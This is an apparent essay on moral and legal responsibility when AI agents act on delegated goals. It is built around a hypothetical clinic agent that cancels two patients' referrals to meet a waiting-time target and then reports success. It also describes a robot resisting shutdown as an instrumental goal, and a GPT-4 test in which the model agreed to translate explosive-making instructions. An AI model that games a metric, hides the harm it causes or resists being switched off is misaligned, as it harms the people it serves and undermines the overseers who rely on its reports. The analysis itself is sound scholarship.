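# Responsibility and accountability when agents act on delegated goals

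## Delegated goals and the meanings of responsibility

In delegation, one party, the principal, sets a goal and gives another party, the delegate, the work of reaching it. For example, a restaurant owner may tell the cook to have lunch ready for forty people by noon, but leave the shopping, the order of work and most of the menu to the cook. The principal may be a person or an organisation, and the delegate may be a person, a firm or a piece of software. When the result harms someone, it is often unclear who is responsible, partly because several parties contributed to it and partly because "responsible" has several meanings.

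Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, that when principals delegate, they divide up a job and also assign authority and responsibility, and with them accountability for the outcome. They sort cases by features such as how coarse the request is, how much freedom the delegate has, how often the principal checks, how hard the result is to verify and whether anyone can undo it. Sending an email, for example, is harder to undo than drafting one. A principal who hands over a coarse goal instead of a list of steps leaves the delegate to work out the sub-tasks, and those can introduce harms the principal never considered.

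An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and takes steps towards a goal with little human direction. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 such products. To be included, a system had to make consequential decisions without continuous input from its user, break a high-level objective such as "make money" into smaller ones, change things in the world through other software, and cope with instructions that leave a lot out. Agents can now complete tasks that would take a skilled person hours. The testing organisation METR keeps a running record, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which gives each model a "time horizon". This is the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5, added in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and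 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, another METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that abilities relevant to AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

A time horizon measures how hard a task is. METR corrects the misreading that it measures how long an agent can run unattended. METR's tasks are mostly software problems with a clear test of success, and results on everyday work are less consistent. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes an agent's capability, or how well it performs on tests, from its autonomy, or how far it acts without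 its user. A very capable agent may still stop for approval at every step, so somebody has to decide how much autonomy it gets.

### Five senses of responsibility

People who disagree about who is responsible for an AI system's behaviour sometimes mean different things by "responsible". *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) starts from the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" and, following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, gives it four readings: A caused O, A had a role that covered O, A is legally liable for O, or A is morally responsible for O. The paper divides moral responsibility into two kinds. A may be the author of O, so that it makes sense to ask for A's reasons, or A may deserve resentment, punishment or a demand for an apology. The paper calls the second kind "moral accountability". "Blameworthiness" is a more familiar term for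 it, and using that term leaves "accountability" free to mean a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences, an idea the paper does not emphasise.

That makes five senses, and everyday life supplies cases where each turns up without the rest, or nearly so.

Causal responsibility means having helped to bring something about. Suppose a man sneezes on a staircase, and a startled stranger drops her phone and cracks its screen. He is a cause of the damage, but nobody would blame him, charge him for the repair or ask him to account for himself. Porter and colleagues define a cause broadly, as any necessary element of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. By that definition, the stranger's loose grip and the stone steps are also causes.

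Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. A lifeguard has it even when nobody is in the pool. Porter and colleagues propose checking whether a role is clear, suits its context, is achievable with the support available and does not clash with the holder's other duties. They start from the assumption that an AI system can have tasks but no moral or legal duties, which is the majority position among philosophers and lawyers. On their account, it has no legal duties because no legal system recognises it as a person, and no moral duties because it cannot choose to act otherwise.

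Blameworthiness means deserving blame for an outcome. Someone who repeats a friend's secret at a party to get a laugh deserves blame, even if they have broken no law, hold no official role and report to no one. Blameworthiness always involves causal responsibility too, since a person who had no part in causing the friend's embarrassment could not deserve blame for it.

Liability is a legal duty to pay, repair or undergo punishment. Porter and colleagues list causation as a necessary condition of liability. That is right for negligence, the ordinary claim over careless harm, where the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm of the kind the duty covers. But the condition fits insurance badly, because an insurer owes a householder money for storm damage that the insurer neither caused nor could have prevented. It is also an awkward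 fit for vicarious liability, which Porter and colleagues mention in passing, where an employer pays for a wrong that an employee committed.

A taxpayer can be accountable for her tax return even if she filled it in perfectly. If the tax office picks her at random for an audit, she has to justify the return to an official who can fine her.

Porter and colleagues also set out which senses depend on which. Causation is necessary for liability and for moral authorship, a legal duty is necessary for liability, and a moral duty or standard is necessary for blame. None of these is sufficient. They cite guidance in which NHS England tells patient safety investigators to avoid the word "cause" because readers associate it so strongly with blame. If causing something is not enough to deserve blame for it, investigators can trace causes without accusing anyone, and the guidance looks overcautious.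 Still, it is good evidence that people readily confuse one sense with another.

### Control and knowledge

Most philosophers hold that a person who causes a harm deserves blame for it only if two conditions are met. The control condition is met if the person could, in practice, have chosen not to bring the outcome about. A driver whose well-maintained brakes fail without warning had no such choice. The knowledge condition is met if the person knew or could reasonably have foreseen what would follow. It is not met when a host serves walnuts to a guest with an allergy that nobody mentioned.

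Philosophers disagree about what each condition requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* sets out one standard account of control, the power to have done otherwise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes a range of candidates for the knowledge condition. A person might have to realise that the act is wrong all things considered, or only believe that it has the features that make it wrong, or merely be capable of noticing those features. The choice matters for delegation because a principal who never considered how a delegate might reach a target escapes blame under the most demanding version but may not under the least demanding one.

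The knowledge and control conditions also overlap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* records that some philosophers treat knowledge as a component of control, although the orthodox view keeps the two separate. *Responsibility of AI Systems* (Dastani and Yazdanpanah, 2022) gives an example that shows why one might merge them. A self-driving car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian whom a building had hidden from its sensors. A safer path existed, but the car had no information showing that it was safer, so in a sense the alternative was not available. The paper adds that this excuse weakens if the car could have obtained the information, for instance from a camera on the building. The excuse also weakens for a human principal who could have found out with one phone call.

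Porter and colleagues apply the conditions to an invented shipping accident, in which the answer differs for each party and for each act or omission. A crewless cargo ship loses its connection to the operator steering it from shore, and an AI collision-avoidance system takes over. Rain and salt deposits have degraded the camera images, the system fails to classify an approaching vessel in time, and several of that vessel's crew die. The operator had a role responsibility to steer clear but no control once the connection was lost, so the failure to steer is not morally attributable to the operator, though a failure to radio a warning might be. The ship's owner could have had the cameras cleaned and could probably have foreseen the consequences of leaving them dirty. The manufacturer had judged the system safe to install, but how much it could have foreseen is harder to say, because a trained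 image classifier can fail in unusual conditions that nobody listed in advance.

### Four things that delegation separates

Control and knowledge are conditions on a single party. Four more notions help explain how a delegated goal spreads across several parties. Intention concerns the outcomes someone chooses an action to bring about, whether as ends or as means, and researchers have proposed formal tests for it. Action is the step that changes something in the world. Preference is what a party wants or would choose, stated or not. Competence is the ability to bring about a result reliably.

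A woman who prunes her own apple tree supplies all four herself. She wants a better crop, intends to get it by cutting back the branches, does the cutting and knows how. If a branch lands on the neighbour's greenhouse, she is the only person for the neighbour to hold accountable.

Now suppose she owns an orchard and employs a pruner. She still wants the crop, but he does the cutting and may have skill that she lacks. The intention is partly hers and partly his, since he has taken up her goal in return for a wage. He also has his own preferences, such as getting home early. Economists study this as the principal-agent problem, in which a delegate with different motives may put them first, withhold information or act against the principal's original intent. The split is still only partial, because the pruner can see the greenhouse, object that the job is dangerous and refuse to do it. If he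 goes ahead carelessly, the neighbour can blame him and sue him, and the owner can dismiss him.

Responsibility is more divided when the agent is an AI system. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that people still specify most of the end goals, while the system forms the sub-goals and carries out the plan. A passenger in a driverless taxi names a destination, and the car does the rest, including manoeuvres that leave no time to consult anyone. They note that this autonomy reduces human control, which is one of the two conditions of blame. There are also several human parties in place of the single employer. The developer builds the system and shapes how it tends to choose. The deployer puts it to work and decides which records and accounts it can reach. The user gives it the task and may be unable to judge how, or how well, the system completed it. Whether the software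 itself intends anything is contested, and Staufer and colleagues say they use verbs such as "choose" and "pursue" as shorthand for computation, without attributing human-like intentions to the products.

Human and AI delegates also differ in what they will do without comment. Organisation theorists use the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without moral scrutiny. Tomašev and colleagues argue that safety training and standing instructions set this range in current AI systems, which carry out any request that isn't firmly prohibited. They would like agents to stop and query requests that are permitted but doubtful in context. Good employees often do this unprompted, which is one reason employers can give them vague goals.

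### The clinic

A goal that sounds precise can still be vague. For example, ten patients are waiting to see a specialist at a clinic. Eight have waited 10 days and two have waited 60, so the average wait is (8 × 10 + 2 × 60) ÷ 10 = 20 days. The clinic's manager tells an AI agent with access to the referral system to bring the average below 14 days, but does not specify how.

| Change to the waiting list | Who remains on it | Average wait |
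|---|---|---|
| None | Eight at 10 days, two at 60 | 20 days |
| Treat one 10-day patient | Seven at 10 days, two at 60 | About 21 days |
| Treat one 60-day patient | Eight at 10 days, one at 60 | About 16 days |
| Treat both 60-day patients | Eight at 10 days | 10 days |
| Cancel both 60-day referrals | Eight at 10 days | 10 days |

Treating the two patients who have waited longest meets the target, and so does cancelling their referrals. Either way, the same eight people remain, so the average wait is the same. Treating someone who has waited only 10 days raises the average. Treatment takes a specialist's time and a room, whereas cancellation only takes a change to a database entry. An optimisation system, which searches for the action that scores best on some measure, would cancel the referrals if it considered only the average and the resources used. AI researchers call such a measure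 misspecified because it captures only part of what the people who set it wanted.

The case also scores badly on two of the features that Tomašev and colleagues list. A reviewer can check the average in seconds but has to open the two patients' records to find out whether they ever saw a doctor. A cancelled referral is easy to restore the same day, but perhaps not after a month in which an untreated condition has got worse.

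Suppose the agent cancels both referrals and reports an average of 10 days. The manager had asked for a lower number and never mentioned cancellation. The clinic, as deployer, had given the agent permission to edit referrals because the agent needed it to manage bookings. The developer had trained the underlying model to complete tasks efficiently and had never heard of this clinic. The agent changed the two entries. Who wanted the two patients off the list, who meant them to lose their appointments, whose act was the cancellation, and who could have foreseen the effect on them and found another way?

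## Intention: who meant the outcome to happen

The clinic's agent cancelled two referrals, and two patients lost their appointments. Whether anyone meant that to happen depends on what counts as intending an outcome. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists mostly agree that people intend the goals they set out to reach. They disagree about whether people also intend harms that they foresee and accept without wanting them.

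### Acting with an intention

Much of the modern discussion starts from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957), which Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, reads as an account of what it is to do something on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) separates three uses of the word. A woman may intend to visit the zoo on Thursday, she may shake a tin with the intention of getting the last biscuit out, and she may simply be shaking the tin intentionally. The second use matters most for delegated goals, because it connects an act to its purpose.

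Anscombe identified the intention in an action by asking "Why?". A receptionist crossing out a name might answer that it is to shorten the list, and that shortening the list is to meet a target. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, notes that these answers reverse the order of planning, since a planner starts from the target and works back to the name. Thompson also describes Anscombe's comparison between a shopper with a list and a detective who follows the shopper and writes down each purchase. If the list and the basket don't match, the shopper changes the basket, whereas the detective changes the list. An intention works like the shopper's list and a prediction like the detective's, which is one way to tell intending from foreseeing.

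Intending also differs from wanting. A man may want cake more than anything else on the menu and still not have decided to order it. In 1987 the American philosopher Michael Bratman argued that the missing element is commitment to a plan. On his account, an intention controls what a person does, and the person does not readily reconsider it and has to work out how to carry it out. Someone who intends to be in Rome in May, for example, has to find a flight. Plans usually start out incomplete, and the planner fills them in later. Bratman also argues that intentions should be coherent, so anyone who intends an end and believes that some means is necessary to it should intend the means too or give up the end. Some philosophers deny that this requirement exists. Even if it does, it does not apply to the clinic's manager, who had an incomplete plan to lower the average and did not believe that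 cancelling referrals was necessary.

Foresight is hard to separate from intention. In a case adapted from Anscombe, a man whose job is to pump water into a house learns that the water is poisoned but keeps pumping for the wage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he poisons the household intentionally, although he neither intends nor wants the harm. He is a delegate doing what his employer pays him to do, but few people would accept the wage as an excuse.

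Some behaviour looks purposeful without involving any intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry on action, places a spider's goal-directed movements between involuntary behaviour and intentional action. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, credits early cybernetics with showing that a machine can also pursue a target, by sensing its distance from the target and acting to reduce that distance. A car's cruise control does this when it holds a set speed. Feedback explains how a system pursues a target, but not how it settles on one target among several.

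### Means and side effects

Criminal lawyers distinguish direct from oblique intent. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) surveys the English and American law on both. A person directly intends a result if they act in order to bring it about, even if the result is unlikely. If a gunman fires from so far away that he will probably miss, but hits, he still intended to hit. The intended result may also be only a step towards something else. In an English case from 1960, a man bribed a mayor as part of an attempt to expose corruption, and the court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official.

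Oblique intent covers side effects that a person regards as virtually certain. In the standard example, a man puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. He does not want to kill the passengers but knows that they will die if the bomb goes off. Even if the bomb works only one time in ten, Ashton's definition counts the deaths as obliquely intended, because they are almost certain if his plan succeeds. An exception protects people who are trying to prevent the harm they risk causing, such as a father who throws his child from a burning house.

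English law can treat a bomber as a murderer even if he foresaw the deaths but did not aim at them. Many moral philosophers give more weight to the difference between aiming at a harm and foreseeing it. The doctrine of double effect, usually credited to Thomas Aquinas, holds that causing a serious harm as a side effect of doing good is sometimes permissible, even when causing the same harm as a means to the same good would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the example of two bomber pilots. One kills civilians to break the enemy's will. The other attacks a military target, knowing that just as many civilians will die. Under the doctrine, the first pilot acts wrongly, while the second pilot's attack may be permissible.

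The doctrine permits the second only if the good is serious enough to justify the deaths, and most versions also require the pilot to look for less harmful alternatives. A doctor cannot justify giving a lethal dose of morphine for kidney stones by saying she intended only to relieve the pain. The cancellations at the clinic fail both conditions, because a better average does not justify leaving two people without care, and the agent could have reached the same average by having them treated. So the doctrine would not excuse the cancellations even if the missed treatment were only a side effect.

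### A counterfactual test

Applying any of this to software requires a definition of intention that does not depend on asking the software what it meant. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers one, which compares what the agent did with something else it could have done. If making the other action certain to bring about a particular outcome too would make that action just as good for the agent, the agent intended the outcome.

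In their first example, Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. Suppose the insurer pays 50,000 and the garage was worth 20,000 to Bob, so the fire leaves him 30,000 better off. If he were certain to receive the 50,000 anyway, he would do better to leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were certain to burn anyway, he would still gain 30,000 from the fire and would still light it, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

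Another of their examples concerns means. A robot with the task of fetching coffee gets the beans, operates the espresso machine and resists anyone who tries to switch it off before it has finished. If the beans were certain to be in the machine anyway, the robot could skip that step and lose nothing, so it intended to get them there. By the same test, it intended to stay switched on, just as it intended to supply the coffee, even though nobody asked it to resist. AI safety researchers call such steps instrumental goals.

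Ward and colleagues refine the test in two ways. Alice gives to charity to help, to look generous and to get a tax deduction, and none of these alone would move her to give. The test therefore has to guarantee several outcomes together. It uses the smallest set that would remove her reason to give, so the charity's newsletter, which she also receives, does not count as intended. The second refinement deals with luck. A spy sends false signals to lure submarines into a minefield. On some days the signal never arrives, and a submarine strays into the mines by chance. The spy wanted that result but did not intentionally cause it, so the test guarantees an outcome only where the agent's choice makes a difference.

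The full definition compares two expected utilities, that is, averages of how good the possible results are for the agent, weighted by their probabilities. Let π be the policy the agent followed and π′ an alternative. Let Y be a set of outcomes and W the circumstances in which they count. The agent intended Y in W if

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ when Y is fixed, throughout W, at the values π would give it,

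and if nothing smaller than Y and W would satisfy the inequality. The calculation uses the agent's own picture of the world. Louis, for instance, is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not know who the pedestrian was, so he did not intend to kill his uncle by that route.

This work builds on *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). Roughly, it defines a person as intending an outcome of their action if they would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome. Suppose a bystander diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a side track, where it kills one man. The bystander would have diverted it even if that had no effect on the man, and so does not intend his death. In another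 version, the side track loops back towards the five, and only the collision with the man stops the trolley. The bystander would not have diverted the trolley if it were going to miss the man, and so intends the collision.

Ward and colleagues think the 2018 definition goes wrong when it moves from this idea to particular outcomes. It counts an outcome as intended if the agent acts to influence the matter in question and the outcome is the best one that might result. Consider a recommendation system that earns a reward for as long as a user watches. It shows addictive videos, which keep the user watching. Occasionally the user falls asleep with the app running, which earns the system even more reward but is beyond its influence. The 2018 definition implies that the system intends the viewing that happens during sleep but not the viewing it caused. Ward and colleagues prove that under the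 newer definition, an agent can intend only what its decision causes in its own model of the world.

They also check their definition against requirements Ashton drew from the law. The agent must foresee the result, based on its own beliefs. The result need not be likely, and a failed attempt still shows intent. An agent that intends an end also intends the necessary means, and intending a future result requires a commitment to act. The definition meets all of these requirements. It deliberately covers only direct intent, so it does not meet Ashton's further requirement that foreseen side effects can count as obliquely intended. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) explains that under a narrow definition, unacceptable outcomes can pass as unintended side effects. It adds oblique intent to two earlier formal accounts without requiring knowledge of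 what the agent values.

Ashton's own definition of direct intent is too broad. It requires only that the agent could foresee causing the result and had an alternative less likely to cause it. By that standard the plane bomber directly intends the deaths, which leaves few cases for oblique intent to cover. A driver who could have stayed at home also intends any accident he knew he might have. Ashton acknowledges that an autonomous car following such a rule might never leave the garage, but defends the clause as a description of how courts infer aims from conduct, a role better suited to a rule of evidence than to a definition.

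### Tests on trained systems

A trained system's picture of the world is hard to infer from its internal workings, so Ward and colleagues add a version of the test that uses only behaviour. An experimenter arranges for an outcome to happen whatever the system does, then watches whether the system changes its behaviour. The two versions agree if the system always finds the best policy after any change to its surroundings and gives up its default policy only for a real gain. Few systems fully meet those conditions.

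Their clearest case comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. Earlier researchers had trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the agent ran on to the right-hand end. It therefore did not intend to get the coin, even though its designers had rewarded it for collecting coins. Another agent, trained on levels with coins in many places, no longer headed for the end of the level when a coin was directly in front of it, so by the test it did intend to get the coin. On the original levels, the two agents would have been hard to tell apart.

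Ward and colleagues then tried the test on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin, with a warning about allergies. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get medical attention. In another trial, they told it to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit and stopped once the user said the word, but kept hinting when the user said "apple". When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steered the user towards "monkey" first.

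In a less successful trial, GPT-4 agreed to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user mentioned already knowing how to make it. Because its behaviour changed once the outcome was guaranteed, the test, taken literally, implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the French text described, or that the word "C-4" may have led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful. The added sentence guaranteed the outcome but also named the explosive. Naming the explosive in both requests would have separated the two effects. The ambulance sentence has a similar problem, because it also changes what counts as good medical advice. These trials are single-exchange illustrations and give much weaker evidence than the game, where the experimenters could move the coin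 without changing anything else.

A later method, proposed in *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), measures intention by degrees. It uses two quantities to judge an autonomous system after it has caused harm. "Agency" is the range over which the system's choices could have changed the probability of the event. The "intention quotient" is where its actual choices fall within that range, from making the event least likely to making it most likely. A car that could easily have avoided a pedestrian, but steered as if to hit her, scores high on both. The method then generates variations on the episode to gather more evidence, because the quotient alone cannot distinguish an agent's aims from side effects. The cancellations at the clinic, for example, made it as likely as possible that the two patients would go untreated, so on that episode alone the agent would get the highest possible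 score for intending that outcome.

### The clinic and the problem of closeness

Ward and colleagues designed their test to make that distinction. In the first hypothetical case, the clinic's agent pursues only a lower average, and the comparison is between cancelling the two referrals and leaving the list alone.

| Outcome guaranteed while the agent leaves the list alone | Average wait | As good as cancelling? |
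|---|---|---|
| None | 20 days | No |
| The two patients leave the list | 10 days | Yes |
| The two patients go untreated | 20 days | No |

The agent intended the two patients to leave the list, but it did not intend them to go untreated, because leaving them untreated does not improve the average.

Many people will find this too convenient. Cancelling a referral to a specialist is so close to denying someone the specialist's care that it seems like a trick to say the agent meant one and not the other. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Chyrowicz (2023), in *Niebezpieczne związki*, traces it to Philippa Foot's paper on abortion and double effect. Foot imagined a party of cavers trapped behind a large man stuck in the only exit. They blow him up with dynamite and say they never intended to kill him, only to blow him into small pieces. Nobody would accept this excuse, but it is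 hard to state a rule that rejects it and still accepts the second bomber pilot's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no clear solution has emerged.

The problem gets worse if the agent also cares about saving the specialist's time, as it must if it preferred cancelling to treating. Both actions take the patients off the list and bring the average to 10 days, so only the time saved can explain the choice. But an hour that the specialist doesn't spend on a patient is almost the same thing as the patient's missed treatment. The missed treatment is a side effect if the modeller draws it and the freed hour as separate results of the cancellation, but it is an intended means if the modeller draws it as what frees the hour. Both drawings describe the same events at the clinic, so in this version the closeness problem is a real flaw in the definition.

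In the simpler version, where only the average matters, the verdict seems to me to reflect something true about this kind of harm, and it can be tested. If the two patients found a specialist elsewhere, an agent that wanted them untreated would try to stop them, while an agent that wanted them off the list would do nothing. The remedies also differ, since counting cancelled patients in the average would correct the second agent's behavior but not the first's.

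We also have some reason to distrust the feeling that the agent must have meant the harm. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more inclined to call a side effect intentional when they disapprove of it. If both patients had recovered weeks earlier and nobody had updated the list, the agent would have made the same two edits for the same reason, but hardly anyone would say it meant to leave two people untreated.

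Accepting the verdict does not excuse anyone, because the agent may still have intended the harm obliquely. If its model predicted that cancelled patients would almost certainly go without care, it obliquely intended that outcome. If its model contained nothing about treatment, it did not intend the harm even obliquely, and the question of intent shifts to whoever left treatment out.

Warren Quinn proposed another solution to the closeness problem. He asked whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something to further its purpose, and whether that involvement harms them. The harm itself need not be useful. The clinic's agent singled out these two patients because removing them would lower the average most, and the removal hurt them. This is direct use of the victims in Quinn's sense, which he thought needed a stronger justification than harm to bystanders. His proposal fits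 the clinic better than either drawing of the causal model. It fits some other cases less well, because a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect others also involves himself directly in a harmful plan, and most people admire him for it.

### Whether machines have intentions

All of this assumes that software can intend something. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed judging claims about a system's intentions by how well they predict its behaviour. One could in principle predict a chess computer's next move from the physics of its circuits or from its program, but an opponent does better by assuming that it wants to win and will find a good move. For Dennett, if this strategy reliably predicts a wide range of behaviour, there is no further fact about whether the machine really has beliefs and desires. The strategy also works on a thermostat,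 but it adds almost nothing to a plain description of the mechanism. Ward and colleagues similarly say that their behavioural test suits a system better the more closely the system resembles a rational agent.

Others deny that the words apply. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan warned in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) against casually saying that such models believe, know or intend things. A language model produces likely continuations of text, and text written by people is full of purposes, so its output will sound purposeful whether or not the model has any purposes. Anscombe's followers have a different reason for doubt. They hold that someone who acts for a reason knows what they are doing and why, and that this knowledge is part of what makes the act intentional. An agent that cancels referrals and then prints a reason may not have been guided by that reason. On this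 view, the clinic's agent, like the spider, does not act intentionally.

Shanahan's warning applies most strongly to a model that only answers questions and less to an agent that revises its plan, checks its progress and keeps acting for hours, because a purpose that persists through obstacles and changes of method is harder to explain as borrowed phrasing.

Ashton takes a middle position, treating intention as a role that different kinds of thing can fill. Crows bend wire into hooks to reach food, octopuses use tools, and a swarm of bees compares several nest sites before it moves. Courts convict companies of crimes, although Ashton concedes that companies consist of people with their own intentions. Bratman's account of this role suggests three tests for a copy of the clinic's referral system: whether the agent looks for another way to lower the average when the experimenter blocks cancellations,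 whether it avoids steps that would undo its progress, and whether it stops once the average is below 14 days. An agent that does all three has an intention in the functional sense, whether or not it has any subjective experience.

The middle view seems the most useful of the three for tracing a harm, because an investigator can test its claims. It does not show that the agent deserves blame. Ashton leaves open whether a machine's intent should affect its culpability in the eyes of the people it harms, and recommends asking the public through careful experiments.

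### Whether a principal can hand over an intention

Milosevic and Rabhi (2026), in *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns*, argue that one party can pass its obligations to another but not its intent. On their view, if an agent can have an intention of its own, it cannot have got that intention from the manager. In their example, software matches patients to clinical trials and a physician decides whom to enrol. When the shift changes, the duty to decide passes to another physician, but she has to form her own intention to keep patients safe.

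The claim that one agent cannot transfer intent to another is trivially true if intent is defined as an internal state. The formula given for it states only that one agent's intent is not equivalent to another's, which is an assumption rather than a proof. The claim still matters in practice, because an employee may accept a duty and never intend to carry it out. *A static theory of promises* (2008) describes imposing an obligation as an attempt to induce a commitment in someone else, which can fail.

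The content of an intention, meaning the goal and some of the plan, can pass from one party to another. Tomašev and colleagues include "clarity of intent" in their definition of intelligent delegation, which would make little sense if nothing about an intention could be communicated. The pruner takes up the orchard owner's goal well enough to cut the right branches.

With an AI agent, the claim is nearly backwards. The manager's goal shaped everything the agent did, but the agent did not take on the clinic's duty to its patients, if Porter and colleagues are right that software has tasks but no duties. Milosevic and Rabhi themselves say that legal responsibility stays with the people and organisations on whose behalf agents act. So the obligation that would have restrained a human delegate remained only with people who were not watching the list.

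Whether the manager intended the cancellations depends on what the manager had in mind. A manager who told the agent to cancel the two referrals would have intended the cancellations, even though the agent carried them out. The law already treats people this way when they use an unwitting person to commit a crime. A manager who wanted only a better average, but was practically certain that the agent would cancel referrals to get it, would have obliquely intended the cancellations. Ashton notes that courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, which matters for principals who keep their instructions vague on purpose.

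The manager in the example intended only to lower the average, and the developer had never heard of the clinic. Only the agent intended, in the functional sense, for the two patients to leave the list. In the simpler version of the case, nobody directly intended them to go untreated. Many of the ways courts deal with unintended harms do not depend on intent at all.

Suppose the manager opens the log the next morning, sees the two cancellations and leaves them in place because the figures look good. From then on, the manager intends the patients to stay off the list and knows they will probably go without treatment. Ashton insists on judging intent as it stood at the time of the act, so the manager still did not intend the original cancellations, but each further day of waiting is the manager's choice.

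## Action: whose act it is when a delegate carries it out

The clinic's manager never opened the referral system on the day the two patients lost their appointments, and the agent made both edits. A letter saying the clinic had cancelled the referrals would still be accurate, just as a woman can truthfully say she sold her house when her solicitor signed the papers.

How far an act belongs to the principal depends largely on what the delegate decided and knew. A hammer decides nothing, so the blow belongs to whoever swings it. A messenger who delivers a resignation letter makes only trivial choices, so the resignation is the writer's. An employee told to find a receptionist has a real choice to make, so the hiring is the firm's act but the choice of person is the employee's. If a guest's enemy swaps the sugar for poison and a waiter unknowingly serves it, the waiter acts freely, but the law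 treats the enemy as the killer. An AI agent has roughly as much latitude as the employee but no more legal standing than the hammer, and it may know as little about the consequences of its actions as the waiter.

### Acting by proxy

When a spokesperson reads out a statement, her company has announced something. Ludwig (2017) explains in *Proxy Agency* that the company must have authorised her to speak for it, and the audience must recognise that she is speaking in that role. Her words then count as the company's announcement, much as a carved piece of wood counts as a king in chess because the players accept it as one. Some acts do not transfer in this way, and a person who has someone else butter their bread has not buttered it themselves.

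Ludwig's account fits the cancelled referrals well. A referral exists because patients, clinics and specialists accept certain records as decisions, so if the clinic authorised the agent to make those records, the clinic cancelled the referrals. The account is less helpful for physical injury. If a delivery robot knocks over a patient in a corridor, no convention makes the collision the hospital's act, and an investigator has to ask what caused it instead.

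Giving a delegate discretion affects which acts the principal performs intentionally. Ludwig imagines giving someone a power of attorney to manage his investments as she thinks best. He counts as buying and selling shares, but he does not intentionally buy the particular shares she chooses. By the same reasoning, the clinic intentionally managed its waiting list through the agent but did not intentionally cancel these two referrals.

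Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, builds on this account and limits it. Authorisation passes on a power that the principal already has, so nobody can authorise what they have no right to do. If one man orders another to commit a murder, the killing is not a proxy act, although the man who gave the order may be guilty in other ways. The power is also limited in scope. If a company's spokesperson makes an announcement within her brief, the statement is the company's, and the company owes compensation for any damage. If she ignores her instructions, the statement is her own and she owes the compensation, although the company may still be liable for supervising her badly. Garcia-Godinez distinguishes proxy responsibility from vicarious responsibility, in which the conduct remains the employee's own.

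It is hard to say whether the cancellations fell within the agent's brief. The clinic had given the agent permission to edit referrals, but a software permission does not necessarily authorise every edit it makes possible, just as a night cleaner with keys to every office has no authority to read the files. The clinic itself presumably had no right to drop patients who still needed care just to improve an average, and if so, it could not have passed that right to anyone.

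On Garcia-Godinez's account, when a delegate exceeds its authority, the act becomes the delegate's own and the delegate owes the compensation. That works for a spokesperson but not for software, which has no money and, on the usual view, no legal duties. Garcia-Godinez also requires both parties to be agents that can form intentions and accept their roles. If the clinic's software does not qualify, there was never a proxy, and the clinic used a complicated tool. The less the software resembles a colleague, the more the act belongs to the clinic, so deployers have a reason to exaggerate the resemblance.

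Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, starts instead from promise theory, a method for modelling systems made of independent parts. He argues that responsibility lies downstream, with whoever receives an offer or request and decides whether to act on it, just as a thrown ball is caught only if someone chooses to catch it. In an AI agent, a language model proposes a step and the surrounding software carries it out. Since that software could have declined, Burgess holds it responsible for acting. He also holds the agent's owner ultimately responsible for the agent. This is sensible, but it does not follow from the downstream principle, because the owner is upstream of the agent's choices. The owner's responsibility has to rest on something like Ludwig's authorisation.

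### When a later choice breaks the chain

Criminal courts often have to decide whether a second person's choice relieves the first of responsibility for the result. The traditional English rule is that it does if the choice was free, deliberate and informed. In a 2007 case, the House of Lords held that someone who supplies a drug is never guilty of manslaughter if the buyer is a fully informed and responsible adult who takes it and dies.

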